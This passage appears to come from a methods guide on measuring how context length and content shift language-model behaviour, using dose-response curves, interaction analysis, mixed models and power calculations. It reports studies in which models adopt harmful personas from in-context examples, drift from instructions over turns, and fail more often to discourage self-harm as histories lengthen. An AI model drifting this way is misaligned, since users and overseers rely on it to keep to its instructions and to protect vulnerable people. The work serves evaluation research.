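- Logarithmic: y = a + b log x. Every doubling of the dose adds the same amount, so an email matters less when there are already many. The formula doesn't work at a dose of zero.
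- Power law: y = a + bx^c. With c between 0 and 1, each email adds less than the one before, but the total never levels off. This would fit a cause that weakens with repetition without wearing out.
- Saturating: y = a + b(1 − e^(−x/d)). About 63% of the change has arrived by dose d and 95% by 3d. The model may have picked up a pattern that further examples only repeat, or two opposing influences may have come into balance.
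- Threshold: y = a + b / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/w)). Little happens at first, half the change has arrived by dose m, and a small w makes the step abrupt. Possible causes include a limit on the context length that a model can handle, or one answer overtaking another.
- Non-monotone: the curve rises and then falls, or the reverse. A simple version is y = a + bx − cx², which peaks at x = b/(2c). This usually means that at least two causes are pushing in opposite directions. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks, which were higher at 200,000 tokens of padding than at either zero or 800,000, are an example.

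The shape of a dose-response curve is only a hint about its cause. Suppose the shop's agent grants each of 20 borderline requests until the history reaches a threshold length and refuses it from then on, and the 20 thresholds are spread evenly between 10 and 200 emails. The average refusal rate would rise in nearly a straight line, even though the response to each request changes abruptly. Plotting the requests separately would reveal the thresholds.

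A regular dose-response curve does not prove that the dose causes the effect, because a flaw in the design can grow along with the dose. In Tanner's test of Ada's persona, for example, the looped filler produced what looked like a saturating effect of length.

### What each study counts

The dose isn't always an amount of text. In Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, it is the number of turns in a conversation. In Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, it is the number of examples of a behaviour. In every study below, something else grows with the dose:

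| Study | Dose | Levels | What grows with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, talking | Rounds of discussion | 2 to 10 | Tokens and arguments |
| Geng and colleagues, reading | Tokens read | 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 | Arguments |
| Sid-Ali | Turns with verdicts | 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 | Tokens and items to compare |
| *DelusionEval* | Earlier messages added | 0 to at least 350 | Tokens and the chatbot's own replies |
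| Dongre and colleagues, rewriting | Turns | 1 to 8 | Tokens and conflicting instructions |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Examples | Up to 128 | Tokens |
| Tanner | Tokens | About 4,000, 143,000 and 259,000 | Copies of one passage |

Context sizes measured in debate rounds and in verdicts can't be compared directly. Ten rounds of debate may hold far more text than 50 short verdicts, so one study's curve may be flat and another's steep only because they cover different ranges of length. If studies reported tokens alongside their own units, readers could compare the curves on the same scale.

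A single slope can also hide the shape of the curve. In *DelusionEval*, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Using a statistical model, the paper estimates that 100 more messages raise delusional behaviour by about 4 points and relationship-building, such as professing romantic feelings, by about 6, after accounting for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Sycophancy showed no clear change. These estimates assume a straight line, so they can't show whether the first 100 messages caused most of the increase.

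### Choosing the doses

The lowest dose should be zero, since without it there is no way to see a change that is already complete at the shortest history. Above zero, the experimenter needs several small doses. Take an invented agent whose refusals rise by 20 points in the first two turns and then stop rising:

| Turns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10% | 22% | 30% | 30% | 31% | 29% | 30% |

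An experimenter who tested only 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns would fit a line that falls by less than half a point over 45 turns, and might well report that history has no effect. Adding a run with no earlier turns reveals the 20-point rise, but the runs at one and two turns are needed to show how quickly it happened.

Spacing doses evenly on a log scale, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 turns, covers a wide range with few doses and puts many of them at the low end, where a saturating curve bends. Spacing them evenly on an ordinary scale, such as 10, 20, 30 and so on, would miss the bend in the invented series. If a pilot run shows a sudden step, the experimenter can add doses around it.

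The largest context tested should stay below the size at which the model's ability collapses, as Grok 4 Fast's did under heavy padding. Testing easy items with a clear answer at every context size shows where that collapse begins.

The test items should also be the same at every dose. This is difficult with real conversations, because only long ones have 350 earlier messages to add. *DelusionEval* includes a test item at a given depth only if that many earlier messages are available, so the deeper points can come from different conversations than the shallower ones. It also plots curves for a uniform sample, and these are the ones to use for judging the shape of the dose response.

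### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

Geng and colleagues measured how models' answers change after four activities. In debate, two models with opposing views try to convince each other. In persuasion, one model tries to change the other's mind with an assigned technique: facts, values, social norms, empathy or the views of respected figures. Both used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries that one model would answer and the other would refuse.

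In the reading task, the researchers put up to 80,000 words of political works in the model's context and asked for a summary. In the research task, the model searched the web for material about the same works and summarised what it found. Half of the 14 topics leaned conservative and half progressive. Before and after the task, the model took a position on 51 political questions, such as gun control and the death penalty.

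A stated belief was a choice between two opposing statements. To measure action, the researchers asked the model what it would do or gave it simulated tools. In one scenario it approved or denied applicants at a border checkpoint, and GPT-5-mini then judged which position on immigration the decision reflected. The table gives the percentage of cases that shifted, with stated belief before the slash and action after it:

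| | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
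| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The size of a shift depends on how it is measured. Persuasion with facts changed GPT-5's choice 18 percentage points more often than debate did. But when the model rated its agreement from 0 to 100, its rating moved by an average of 29.4 points after persuasion and 29.2 after debate. A choice between two statements changes only when the model's agreement crosses the midpoint, so the same average movement can change the choice much more often in one condition than in another.

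The curves over rounds cover GPT-5 and Claude, with persuasion by facts and by empathy. Stated beliefs changed in the early rounds and then roughly levelled off, while the same models' actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. Measuring only stated beliefs would therefore have suggested that the drift was over. The lowest dose was two rounds, so the curves mostly miss the early rise in stated beliefs.

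The reading doses were 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens, evenly spaced on a log scale. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts with two conservative works, but with two progressive works a shift usually appeared early or not at all. The models mostly held progressive positions already, so they had less room to move in that direction, and this limit can flatten the curve in the same way as a saturating effect of length.

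### Length or argument

None of this separates the effect of length from the effect of content, because the amount of argument grows with the dose. An 80,000-token passage from a political book contains about 16 times as much argument as a 5,000-token passage. To isolate length, Geng and colleagues would have needed a reading condition with text of equal length and no political content.

The direction of the changes does show an effect of content. After reading, stated beliefs tended to move towards the politics of the source. GPT-5 started with the conservative answer to 21.6% of the questions. Conservative works raised this by 7.2 points and progressive works lowered it by 1.4, so the part that depends on the direction of the text is

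(7.2 + 1.4) / 2 = 4.3 points.

The part that both kinds of reading share is

(7.2 − 1.4) / 2 = 2.9 points towards conservative answers.

Random flips in the answers could produce the shared part of the change. When most answers are progressive, random flips turn more progressive answers conservative than the reverse. With 78.4% progressive and 21.6% conservative answers, flipping 5% of all answers at random would raise the conservative share by 0.05 × (78.4 − 21.6), or about 2.8 percentage points. Testing the model with a long neutral text would measure how often answers flip regardless of what the text says.

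AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's first author, argues that statistical tests show the shifts are systematic and not noise. The chi-square test in the paper's main text compares the rates of change of four models, so it shows that the models differ from one another. The consistent direction is better evidence against pure noise. (The summary also describes Grok 4 as "trained on" the conservative works, but the model only read them in its context.)

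To find out whether passages about the survey topics caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues ranked the sentences in six works by how similar they were to each of ten topics. They then either masked the top 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences or gave the model only those sentences to read. With conservative works, Grok 4's results were:

| Sentences selected | Selected sentences masked | Only selected sentences |
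|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| 50 | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The full works shifted 90.0% of Grok 4's answers. Masking made little difference, and the paper attributes the shifts to the overall framing of the works rather than to specific information about the topics. It also claims that the selected sentences caused less change than the full works, but for Grok 4 and conservative works, fifty sentences (perhaps 1,500 words) shifted as many answers as the full text.

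If the text produces the shift without its most relevant sentences, and those sentences also produce it alone, the most likely explanation is that the text is redundant. A political book makes its case many times, so either part is enough. A long context wasn't necessary for the shift with this model and these works, which is the study's most direct evidence on length.

This evidence is still thin. Three works and ten topics give 30 answers per cell, so each answer changes the rate by 3.3 points, and a baseline of 90% leaves little room for a longer text to increase the effect. Grok 4's rate across the whole reading experiment was only 27.2%, so this subset isn't typical. DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted on 16.7% of answers after the full conservative works and on 10.0% to 13.3% after the selected sentences, a difference of one or two answers.

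### Drift that settles at a level

Some researchers have gone beyond describing a curve and proposed a process that would produce it. Dongre and colleagues argue that drift doesn't grow without limit but settles at an equilibrium. They measure drift as the divergence between a model's probabilities for the next token and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, with zero meaning that the two are identical. Call the divergence at turn t D(t). Their account predicts that it changes by

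D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b D(t) + noise.

If b is negative, a high divergence tends to fall and a low one to rise. The level at which it stops changing on average is

D* = −a / b.

Leaving out the noise, the curve over turns is

D(t) = D* + (1 + b)^t (D(0) − D*).

With b = −0.5, half of the remaining gap closes at each turn, which gives a saturating curve.

In the test with the fullest analysis, models rewrote a passage for eight turns. They had to keep to three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while each turn brought a stronger request to break those rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. In some runs, the researchers repeated the original rules at turns 3 and 6. R² is the fraction of the variation in the changes that the fitted line accounts for:

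| | Slope b | Level D* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.250 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.049 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reminders | −1.007 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.432 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reminders | −2.444 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

All the slopes are negative, but pure noise would also produce negative slopes, so they aren't evidence of the restoring force that Dongre and colleagues infer, which would pull a drifting model back. If the divergence at each turn were a random number around 15, unrelated to the turn before, an unusually high value would probably be followed by a lower one. With plenty of data, this would produce a slope of −1 and an R² of 0.5, almost exactly the results for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders. The fit does support the more modest claim that divergence showed no runaway growth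 over eight turns.

A slope below −2 is also a problem, because the formula then predicts swings around D* that grow every turn instead of settling. This happens for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, where 1 + b is −1.444. The 70B model's level rose slightly with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent fall. Reminders worked better in simulated customer-service conversations, where they lowered the average divergence of three models by 6% to 12%.

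A flat curve could also mean that the history moved both models in the same way. GPT-4.1 reads the same growing history as the model under test, along with the original goal, and the curve shows only the divergence between them. Comparing each model with its own answers in a fresh context would avoid this problem.

### Belief as accumulated evidence

Bigelow and colleagues treat each example in the context as evidence about how the model should behave. For each persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, they used a set of 1,000 questions asking whether a statement is something the model would say. The context held up to 128 earlier questions, each with the persona's answer. The persona would answer "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the rest, so a general tendency to say "yes" couldn't be mistaken for adopting the persona.

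For N examples, their equation gives the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona:

z = b + γN^(1 − α).

The probability of that answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here b is the model's starting log-odds, usually well below zero for a harmful persona, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is a discount for repetition. If α is zero, every example adds the same amount to the log-odds. The discount is based on earlier findings that the surprisal of the nth example falls as a power of n. Summing terms proportional to n^(−α) over N examples gives a total roughly proportional to N^(1 − α).

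With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are −4 + √N:

| Examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit the persona | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The persona's answers become the more likely ones after

N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α)) = 4² = 16 examples.

The full equation has another term for activation steering, in which the experimenter adds a vector to the model's internal activations. Across five personas, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's actual probabilities on held-out data, and three other models gave similar correlations. However, the researchers held out steering strengths, not larger numbers of examples, so this doesn't test whether the equation predicts behaviour in longer contexts. They also fitted the equation to averages over many contexts,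 which can be smoother than the results for any single context.

The two accounts differ most at the ends of the curve. In an equilibrium, the probability can level off at any value, and the curve is steepest at the start if b lies between −1 and 0. If evidence accumulates instead, the probability should eventually approach 100%, after a slow start if it began very low. An experiment therefore needs both low and high doses to distinguish the two accounts.

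Sid-Ali argues that the flat curve from 5 to 50 turns rules out gradual updating on evidence and looks like an equilibrium. But the updating could have finished before the fifth turn, since Llama-3.1-70B took on personas after only a few examples. Balanced histories also moved the verdicts, which is a better objection to the evidence account. If "yes" and "no" verdicts are evidence for opposite answers, equal numbers should roughly cancel. The evidence account can explain this shift only if the examples teach the model something else, such as how strict the standard is.

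The equation uses the number of examples, not tokens, so it also predicts that spreading the same examples through neutral text won't change the result. Suppose that in the invented case each example takes 50 tokens and the experimenter adds 450 tokens of filler after each one. The persona should still take over at 16 examples, but this point would move from 800 tokens to 8,000. The curve would stay in the same place if plotted against examples, but would move to the right without changing shape if plotted against tokens on a log scale.

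If the prediction fails, the way it fails is informative:

| | b | γ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler, or filler with no effect | −4 | 1 | 16 |
| Filler itself makes the persona's answers likelier | −3 | 1 | 9 |
| Filler halves the weight of each example | −4 | 0.5 | 64 |

A change in b is an effect of length (or of a flaw in the filler) and would appear even with no examples in the context. A change in γ means that dilution or distance has weakened the effect of the examples, so it would appear only when the context contains some. Estimating both requires testing several numbers of examples, including zero, at each amount of filler. Bigelow and colleagues put their examples back to back, so the number of tokens rose with the number of examples, and their data fit a dose measured in either.

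## What an interaction between length and content shows

When filler weakens the effect of examples, length and content interact. How much an experimenter can attribute to either cause depends on the pattern of results. The table gives five invented patterns for the shop's agent, as refusal rates after 10 emails and after 200. In every pattern, a copy of the agent with an empty context refuses 10% of borderline requests.

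| | Neutral emails, 10 to 200 | Hostile emails, 10 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel rising curves | 15% to 30% | 40% to 55% |
| Flat, separated curves | 10% to 10% | 50% to 50% |
| Curves that fan out | 10% to 10% | 20% to 60% |
| Curves that cross | 20% to 40% | 40% to 20% |
| A shared jump | 40% to 40% | 40% to 40% |

When the curves rise in parallel, lengthening the history adds 15 points whether or not the emails are hostile, and hostility adds 25 points at either length. One figure per factor fully describes the results, although the usual doubts about filler and position still apply to the 15 points.

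Flat, separated curves suggest that content has an effect and length does not. The effect of hostility does not grow between 10 and 200 emails, but it may have built up over the first ten.

When the curves fan out as they do here, a long neutral history doesn't increase refusals, so length alone isn't enough to cause them. But the amount of hostile text grows with length, so refusals may depend on that amount, or length may make the agent more susceptible to any hostility in its context. Testing a history of ten hostile emails and 190 neutral ones would help to separate these explanations. If refusals rose to 60%, length would be the likelier cause. If they stayed near 20%, the amount of hostile text would be the likelier cause, though dilution could hide an effect of length.

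Averages are misleading when the curves cross. Lengthening the history raises refusals by 20 points after neutral emails and lowers them by 20 after hostile ones, perhaps because the agent eventually gives in. The main effects of length and content are both zero, although each factor has a large effect at each level of the other.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, though with different factors. Language models played games with a partner whose message and recent behaviour were both varied. For the model Gemma, changing the message had an effect of 11.90 points after one history of behaviour and −24.32 points after the other. The average, −6.21 points, describes neither effect. The paper gives the interaction as 18.11 points, which is half the difference between the two effects, as in Yates's convention. The interaction appeared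 early in play and did not build up steadily.

The shared jump is visible only because the experiment includes an empty context. The jump is evidence that having a history affects the answers, but the cause could be anything that both kinds of short history contain, such as the agent's own replies. Sid-Ali's results most resemble this pattern, because five turns of balanced verdicts moved the answers about as much as fifty turns of mostly "no" verdicts.

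### Why there is no single percentage for length

In the refund table, lengthening the history raised refusals from 10% to 25% after neutral emails and from 50% to 75% after hostile ones. Length accounts for 23% of the 65-point gap between the short neutral and long hostile cells if it changes before tone, and for 38% if it changes after. Averaging the two orders gives 31%, but only by the convention of splitting the interaction equally.

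The shop's owner might instead ask how much of the problem would go away if one of its causes were removed. Shortening the hostile history would cut refusals from 75% to 50%, which removes 38% of the gap. Making the long history neutral would cut them from 75% to 25%, which removes 77% of the gap. The two shares add up to 115% because removing either cause also removes the 10-point interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

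In an extreme case, the agent refuses 50% of requests when the history is both long and hostile, and 10% in the other three cells. Removing either length or hostility eliminates the whole 40-point increase, but adding either one alone has no effect. Length is therefore responsible for 100% of the increase when measured by removing it and 0% when measured by adding it alone.

The percentage also depends on the levels the experimenter chose. It would be different for the same agent with milder insults or a history of 1,000 emails. Reporting all four rates and the simple effects lets readers answer their own version of the question.

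### How the scale creates or removes an interaction

The odds of refusal are the probability that the agent refuses divided by the probability that it doesn't. In odds, the refund table looks like this:

| | Short history | Long history | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral emails | 1/9 | 1/3 | 3 times |
| Hostile emails | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

Length triples the odds in both rows. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so length adds 1.10 to the log-odds after either kind of email, and the interaction is zero on that scale. From the short neutral cell to the long hostile cell, length multiplies the odds by 3 and hostility multiplies them by 9, for a 27-fold rise. Length therefore accounts for a third of the change in log-odds, whichever factor is changed first.

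A further scale, the logarithm of the refusal rate, reverses the interaction. Length multiplies the rate by 2.5 after neutral emails but only by 1.5 after hostile ones:

| Scale | Effect of length, neutral | Effect of length, hostile | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 25 | Positive |
| Log-odds | 1.10 | 1.10 | Zero |
| Logarithm of the rate | 0.92 | 0.41 | Negative |

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people seem to forget faster in one condition than in another. The experimenter measures the percentage of correct answers but makes a claim about the quality of the information in memory. Loftus drew four curves that could connect the two. Two preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it.

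This happens even with ordinary quantities. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100 km drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. If each wrongly refused customer costs the shop the same amount, percentage points are the right scale, and the longer history adds more to the shop's costs on hostile days. Wagenmakers and colleagues don't object to interpreting an interaction in the observed data this way. But the claim that hostility makes the agent more susceptible to length is about the process that produces refusals. The refund table doesn't support that claim without an argument for measuring the process in percentage points.

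### Interactions that survive any change of scale

A monotone change of scale can stretch some parts of a scale and squeeze others, but it keeps all values in the same order, so it can't turn a rise into a fall. If lengthening the history raises refusals in one row and lowers them in the other, the two effects will still have opposite signs after any such change, which makes the interaction nonremovable.

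A crossover can appear when results are plotted against one factor but not the other, so checking for it requires both plots. Suppose a longer history raises refusals from 20% to 30% when the emails are neutral and lowers them from 60% to 40% when they are hostile. If refusals are plotted against length, the lines for neutral and hostile emails don't cross. If they are plotted against content, the lines for short and long histories do cross, because the long history has the higher rate with neutral emails and the lower rate with hostile ones.

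A factor's two simple effects are its main effect plus and minus half the interaction, so they can differ in sign only if half the interaction is larger than the main effect. In the refund table, the simple effects are 20 ± 5 for length and 45 ± 5 for content. All four are positive, so some monotone change of scale removes the interaction. Converting to log-odds is one such change.

This check agrees with Garcia Marques et al. (2014), who show that the smallest of the three effects in a 2×2 design, with the interaction halved for the comparison, is always uninterpretable. The rule applies to main effects too. Gemma's average message effect of −6.21 points is smaller in size than the halved interaction of 18.11, so the interaction would survive a change of scale, but the average effect could change sign.

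Some interactions are on the boundary between removable and nonremovable, including the fan pattern, where the neutral row stays at exactly 10%. No monotone change of scale can turn zero change into a rise, so in theory the interaction is nonremovable. But an experiment can't show that two rates are exactly equal, so Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable". A claim that length matters only when the content is hostile usually depends on an interaction of this kind.

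Nonremovable interactions seem to be rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant 2×2 interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classed four as nonremovable. They also gave 100 psychology students and academics an example of a removable interaction, and only four recognised it as removable. When rates are noisy, a plot can make a removable interaction look nonremovable, or the reverse. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) proposes a statistical test for removable interactions.

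### Floors and ceilings

A refusal rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, and near either limit a large change in the agent's underlying tendency hardly moves it. Suppose that length triples the odds of refusal after both kinds of email, but the requests are so strong that the agent rarely refuses them after neutral ones:

| | Short history | Long history | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral emails | 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 points |
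| Hostile emails | 25% | 50% | 25 points |

With 100 runs per cell, the neutral row would show about one refusal with the short context and three with the long one, which looks like no effect. An experimenter could easily conclude that length matters only after hostile emails, although it multiplied the odds of refusal by the same factor in both rows.

Ceilings create the opposite pattern. If a very long history pushes the refusal rate towards 100% regardless of its content, the gap between hostile and neutral emails must shrink. Wagenmakers and colleagues make the same point about memory. Recall approaches zero after a long enough delay, so differences between groups must shrink, and this doesn't show which group forgets faster.

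Log-odds help only while the rates stay away from their limits. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, and using them assumes that the measured rate can range all the way between those values. If a faulty parser counts 5% of all answers as refusals, the measured refusal rate cannot fall below 5%, and equal effects on the agent's own odds of refusing will no longer look equal.

The better remedy is to choose test requests whose refusal rates stay well away from 0% and 100% in every cell. Wagenmakers and colleagues also suggest matching the starting points. In a memory experiment, each person would study until they could recall half the list. For the shop, the experimenter could include requests of many strengths and compare those refused about 50% of the time after short neutral emails with others refused about 50% of the time after short hostile ones. The experimenter should select these requests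 using separate runs from the ones analyzed, because a request refused 50% of the time in a few runs may have a rather different true rate. Matching also puts different requests in the two rows, so it should supplement the full analysis.

### Choosing a scale in advance

An experimenter who tries several scales can nearly always find one with an interaction to report. Experimenters should therefore choose the scale, and write down their reason, before collecting data.

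Log-odds have a mechanical justification when the verdict is one word. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and at the standard temperature of 1, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" equals the log-odds between them. The evidence account of personas, in which examples add to the log-odds, also predicts effects on this scale. Neither argument is conclusive, because earlier calculations inside the model need not add up in the same way, and a model that writes out its reasoning first chooses many tokens before the verdict.

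Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against treating a convenient transformation as the true scale. They recommend repeating the analysis on several plausible scales and place more trust in a pattern that appears on all of them. It can also help to know roughly how the underlying process maps onto the response. Loftus shows that if the response rises more and more slowly as the underlying quantity increases, an interaction whose curves spread apart towards higher values is also present on the underlying scale. But log-odds imply an S-shaped mapping for a refusal rate, which doesn't guarantee this over its full range.

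### A model for length, valence and their product

More than two lengths call for a regression. For a refusal, a suitable logistic mixed model is

log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁x + β₂h + β₃xh + u + w.

Here x is the number of times the history's length has doubled since the shortest one, which makes it a logarithm of length. The variable h is 0 for neutral emails and 1 for hostile ones, u is a random effect for the test request and w is a random effect for the language model. The long history in the refund table is 20 times as long as the short one, so x is 0 or 4.32. The table then gives these coefficients, leaving out u and w:

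- β₀ is the log-odds of refusal after a short neutral history, here −2.20, which is a rate of 10%.
- β₁ is the effect of each doubling when the emails are neutral. It is 0.25, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.29.
- β₂ is the effect of hostility in a short history. It is 2.20, which multiplies the odds by nine.
- β₃ is the additional effect of each doubling when the emails are hostile, and here it is zero. A value of 0.1 would multiply the odds by a further 1.11 at each doubling.

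The meaning of β₁ depends on how h is coded. If neutral is −½ and hostile is +½, β₁ is the average effect over both kinds of email. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, explains this coding. A reader's comment on the post describes a hospital study that overlooked how coding affects the coefficients and concluded that leadership mattered in general. The coefficient for leadership was about +1 and the coefficient for its product with hospital size was about −1, so leadership had an effect in small hospitals but none in large ones.

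The sign of β₃ can also mislead. Uri Simonsohn warned on the methods blog Data Colada in 2017 that a positive product term in a logistic regression need not mean a larger effect on the outcome itself. Suppose length raises refusals from 50% to 75% after neutral emails and from 90% to 97% after hostile ones. Length then multiplies the odds of refusal by 3 after neutral emails and by 3.6 after hostile ones, so β₃ is positive, but it raises the refusal rate by 25 percentage points after neutral emails and only 7 after hostile ones. Computing predicted rates for each cell from the fitted model avoids this confusion.

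The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an empty context needs a separate term, which would capture any jump from no context to some context that all content types share. Friendly emails need their own indicator and their own product with x. If the whole history is hostile, the amount of hostile text grows with length, and β₃ includes any effect of that growth. A positive β₃ therefore doesn't by itself mean that length amplifies hostility.

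### Random effects for requests and models

The random effect u allows some requests to be easier to refuse than others. For maths questions, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) similarly fits a logistic mixed model with a separate baseline for each question template, because answers to variants of one template aren't independent.

Leaving u out can distort the effect of length even in a balanced experiment. Suppose length triples the odds of refusal for every request, but half the requests start at a refusal rate of 10% and the other half at 90%. The rates rise to 25% and 96%, so the average goes from 50% to 61%. The odds computed from those averages rise only about 1.5-fold, although they tripled for each request. A table of average rates can therefore show an interaction in log-odds when no individual request has one, or hide an interaction that every request has.

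The effect of length may differ between requests. The model should then include random slopes, which let β₁, β₂ and β₃ vary around their averages. Otherwise the experimenter may mistake a peculiarity of a few requests for a general result.

Treating language models as random is harder to justify. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items and prompts as random so that the results generalise to others like them, but treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive, since no method for clustered data is reliable with so few. A study of two or three models should replace w with a separate coefficient for each model.

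The interaction between length and content can also differ between language models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tests how repeating a statement changes four models' ratings of it. Its regression includes a three-way interaction between repetition, the quality being rated and the language model, and the paper then calculates the effect of repetition for each combination of quality and model. The same approach would give a length-by-valence interaction for each model. Sid-Ali's mixed model crosses the kind of history with the category of the test item but has no term for length, so it can't estimate that interaction.

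### Why repeated samples are not independent

If a model nearly always refuses a request, repeating that request 100 times gives a more precise estimate of how often the model refuses it, but doesn't show how the model treats other requests.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the problem with 52,500 judgments from seven open models, which judged whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times per prompt. The correlation between two judgments of the same item is ρ, and N correlated judgments carry as much information as

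N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the balanced half of their material, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so with these correlations even a million samples of an item are worth at most two. At the median correlation across all their settings, a standard error that treats ten judgments as independent is about 2.7 times too small.

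That calculation concerns an average rate in one cell. A factorial experiment can recover much of the loss by using the same requests in every cell, because a request's general tendency then cancels out of the differences. What remains is variation in the effects. If the interaction for individual requests has a standard deviation τ, and the experiment uses I requests with R runs of each in every cell, the standard error of the average interaction is

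√(τ²/I + 4s²/(IR)),

where s² is the average variance of single runs of the same request. More runs shrink only the second term. If τ is 30 points and there are 20 requests, the standard error can't fall below 30/√20, or 6.7 points, however many times the experimenter repeats them.

In Sid-Ali's data, the bias scores subtract each item's baseline rate, and the correlation between scores for the same item is only 0.066. But each item has about 133 scores, so even this small correlation reduces the effective sample size from 8,387 scores to about 870.

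### The cost of detecting an interaction

Suppose that each cell of a balanced 2×2 experiment has n independent runs and that single outcomes have a standard deviation σ. The average in each cell then has a variance of σ²/n. The interaction is one difference minus another, so it adds and subtracts four averages. Its variance is 4σ²/n, and its standard error is

2σ/√n.

A main effect combines the same four averages but halves the result, so its standard error is σ/√n, half the interaction's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many runs, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

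*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* works through an example with effects of 15 and 25 points, the same as the effects of length in the refund table. An experiment with an 80% chance of finding the main effect statistically significant has only about a 10% chance of finding the interaction significant. Significant estimates of the interaction would be more than three times too large on average, because only an exaggerated estimate could reach significance.

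For the refund table itself, the variance of a single run is p(1 − p), where p is the refusal rate. Over the four cells these variances add up to

0.09 + 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.715.

For 80% power at the 5% level, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. The number of runs needed per cell is therefore

n = 0.715 × 2.80² / 0.10² ≈ 560.

This gives a total of more than 2,200 independent runs. With nearly 300 per cell, the number that puts the interaction two standard errors from zero, the experiment would detect it only about half the time. The same variances give these requirements:

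| | Size | Runs per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of length | 20 points | 35 |
| An interaction of equal size | 20 points | 140 |
| The interaction in the refund table | 10 points | 560 |

All of this applies to interactions measured in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, the table contains no interaction, so the experimenter has to choose the scale before calculating the sample size.

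Researchers often add a second factor to an experiment that has already worked. Data Colada reports that if the original experiment had 80% power, a new one with the same number of runs per cell has at most 51% power to detect an interaction, even if the second factor eliminates the original effect. It also reports that if the second factor reduces the effect by 70%, detecting the interaction with 80% power takes about four times as many runs per cell.

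### When a flat slope supports "no effect"

A non-significant slope for length may mean that length has little effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Suppose the estimated effect of lengthening a neutral history is 2 points, with a standard error of 6. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −10 to 14 points, so the true effect could be almost as large as the 15 points in the refund table.

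An equivalence test asks whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter. The experimenter first chooses a margin, such as 5 points in either direction, and then carries out two one-sided tests, one against an effect below −5 and one against an effect above 5. Both are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. With an estimate of 2 points and a standard error of 1.5, that interval is −0.5 to 4.5, which supports the claim that length makes no important difference. (Wagenmakers and colleagues mention Bayesian methods as another way to measure evidence for a null result.)

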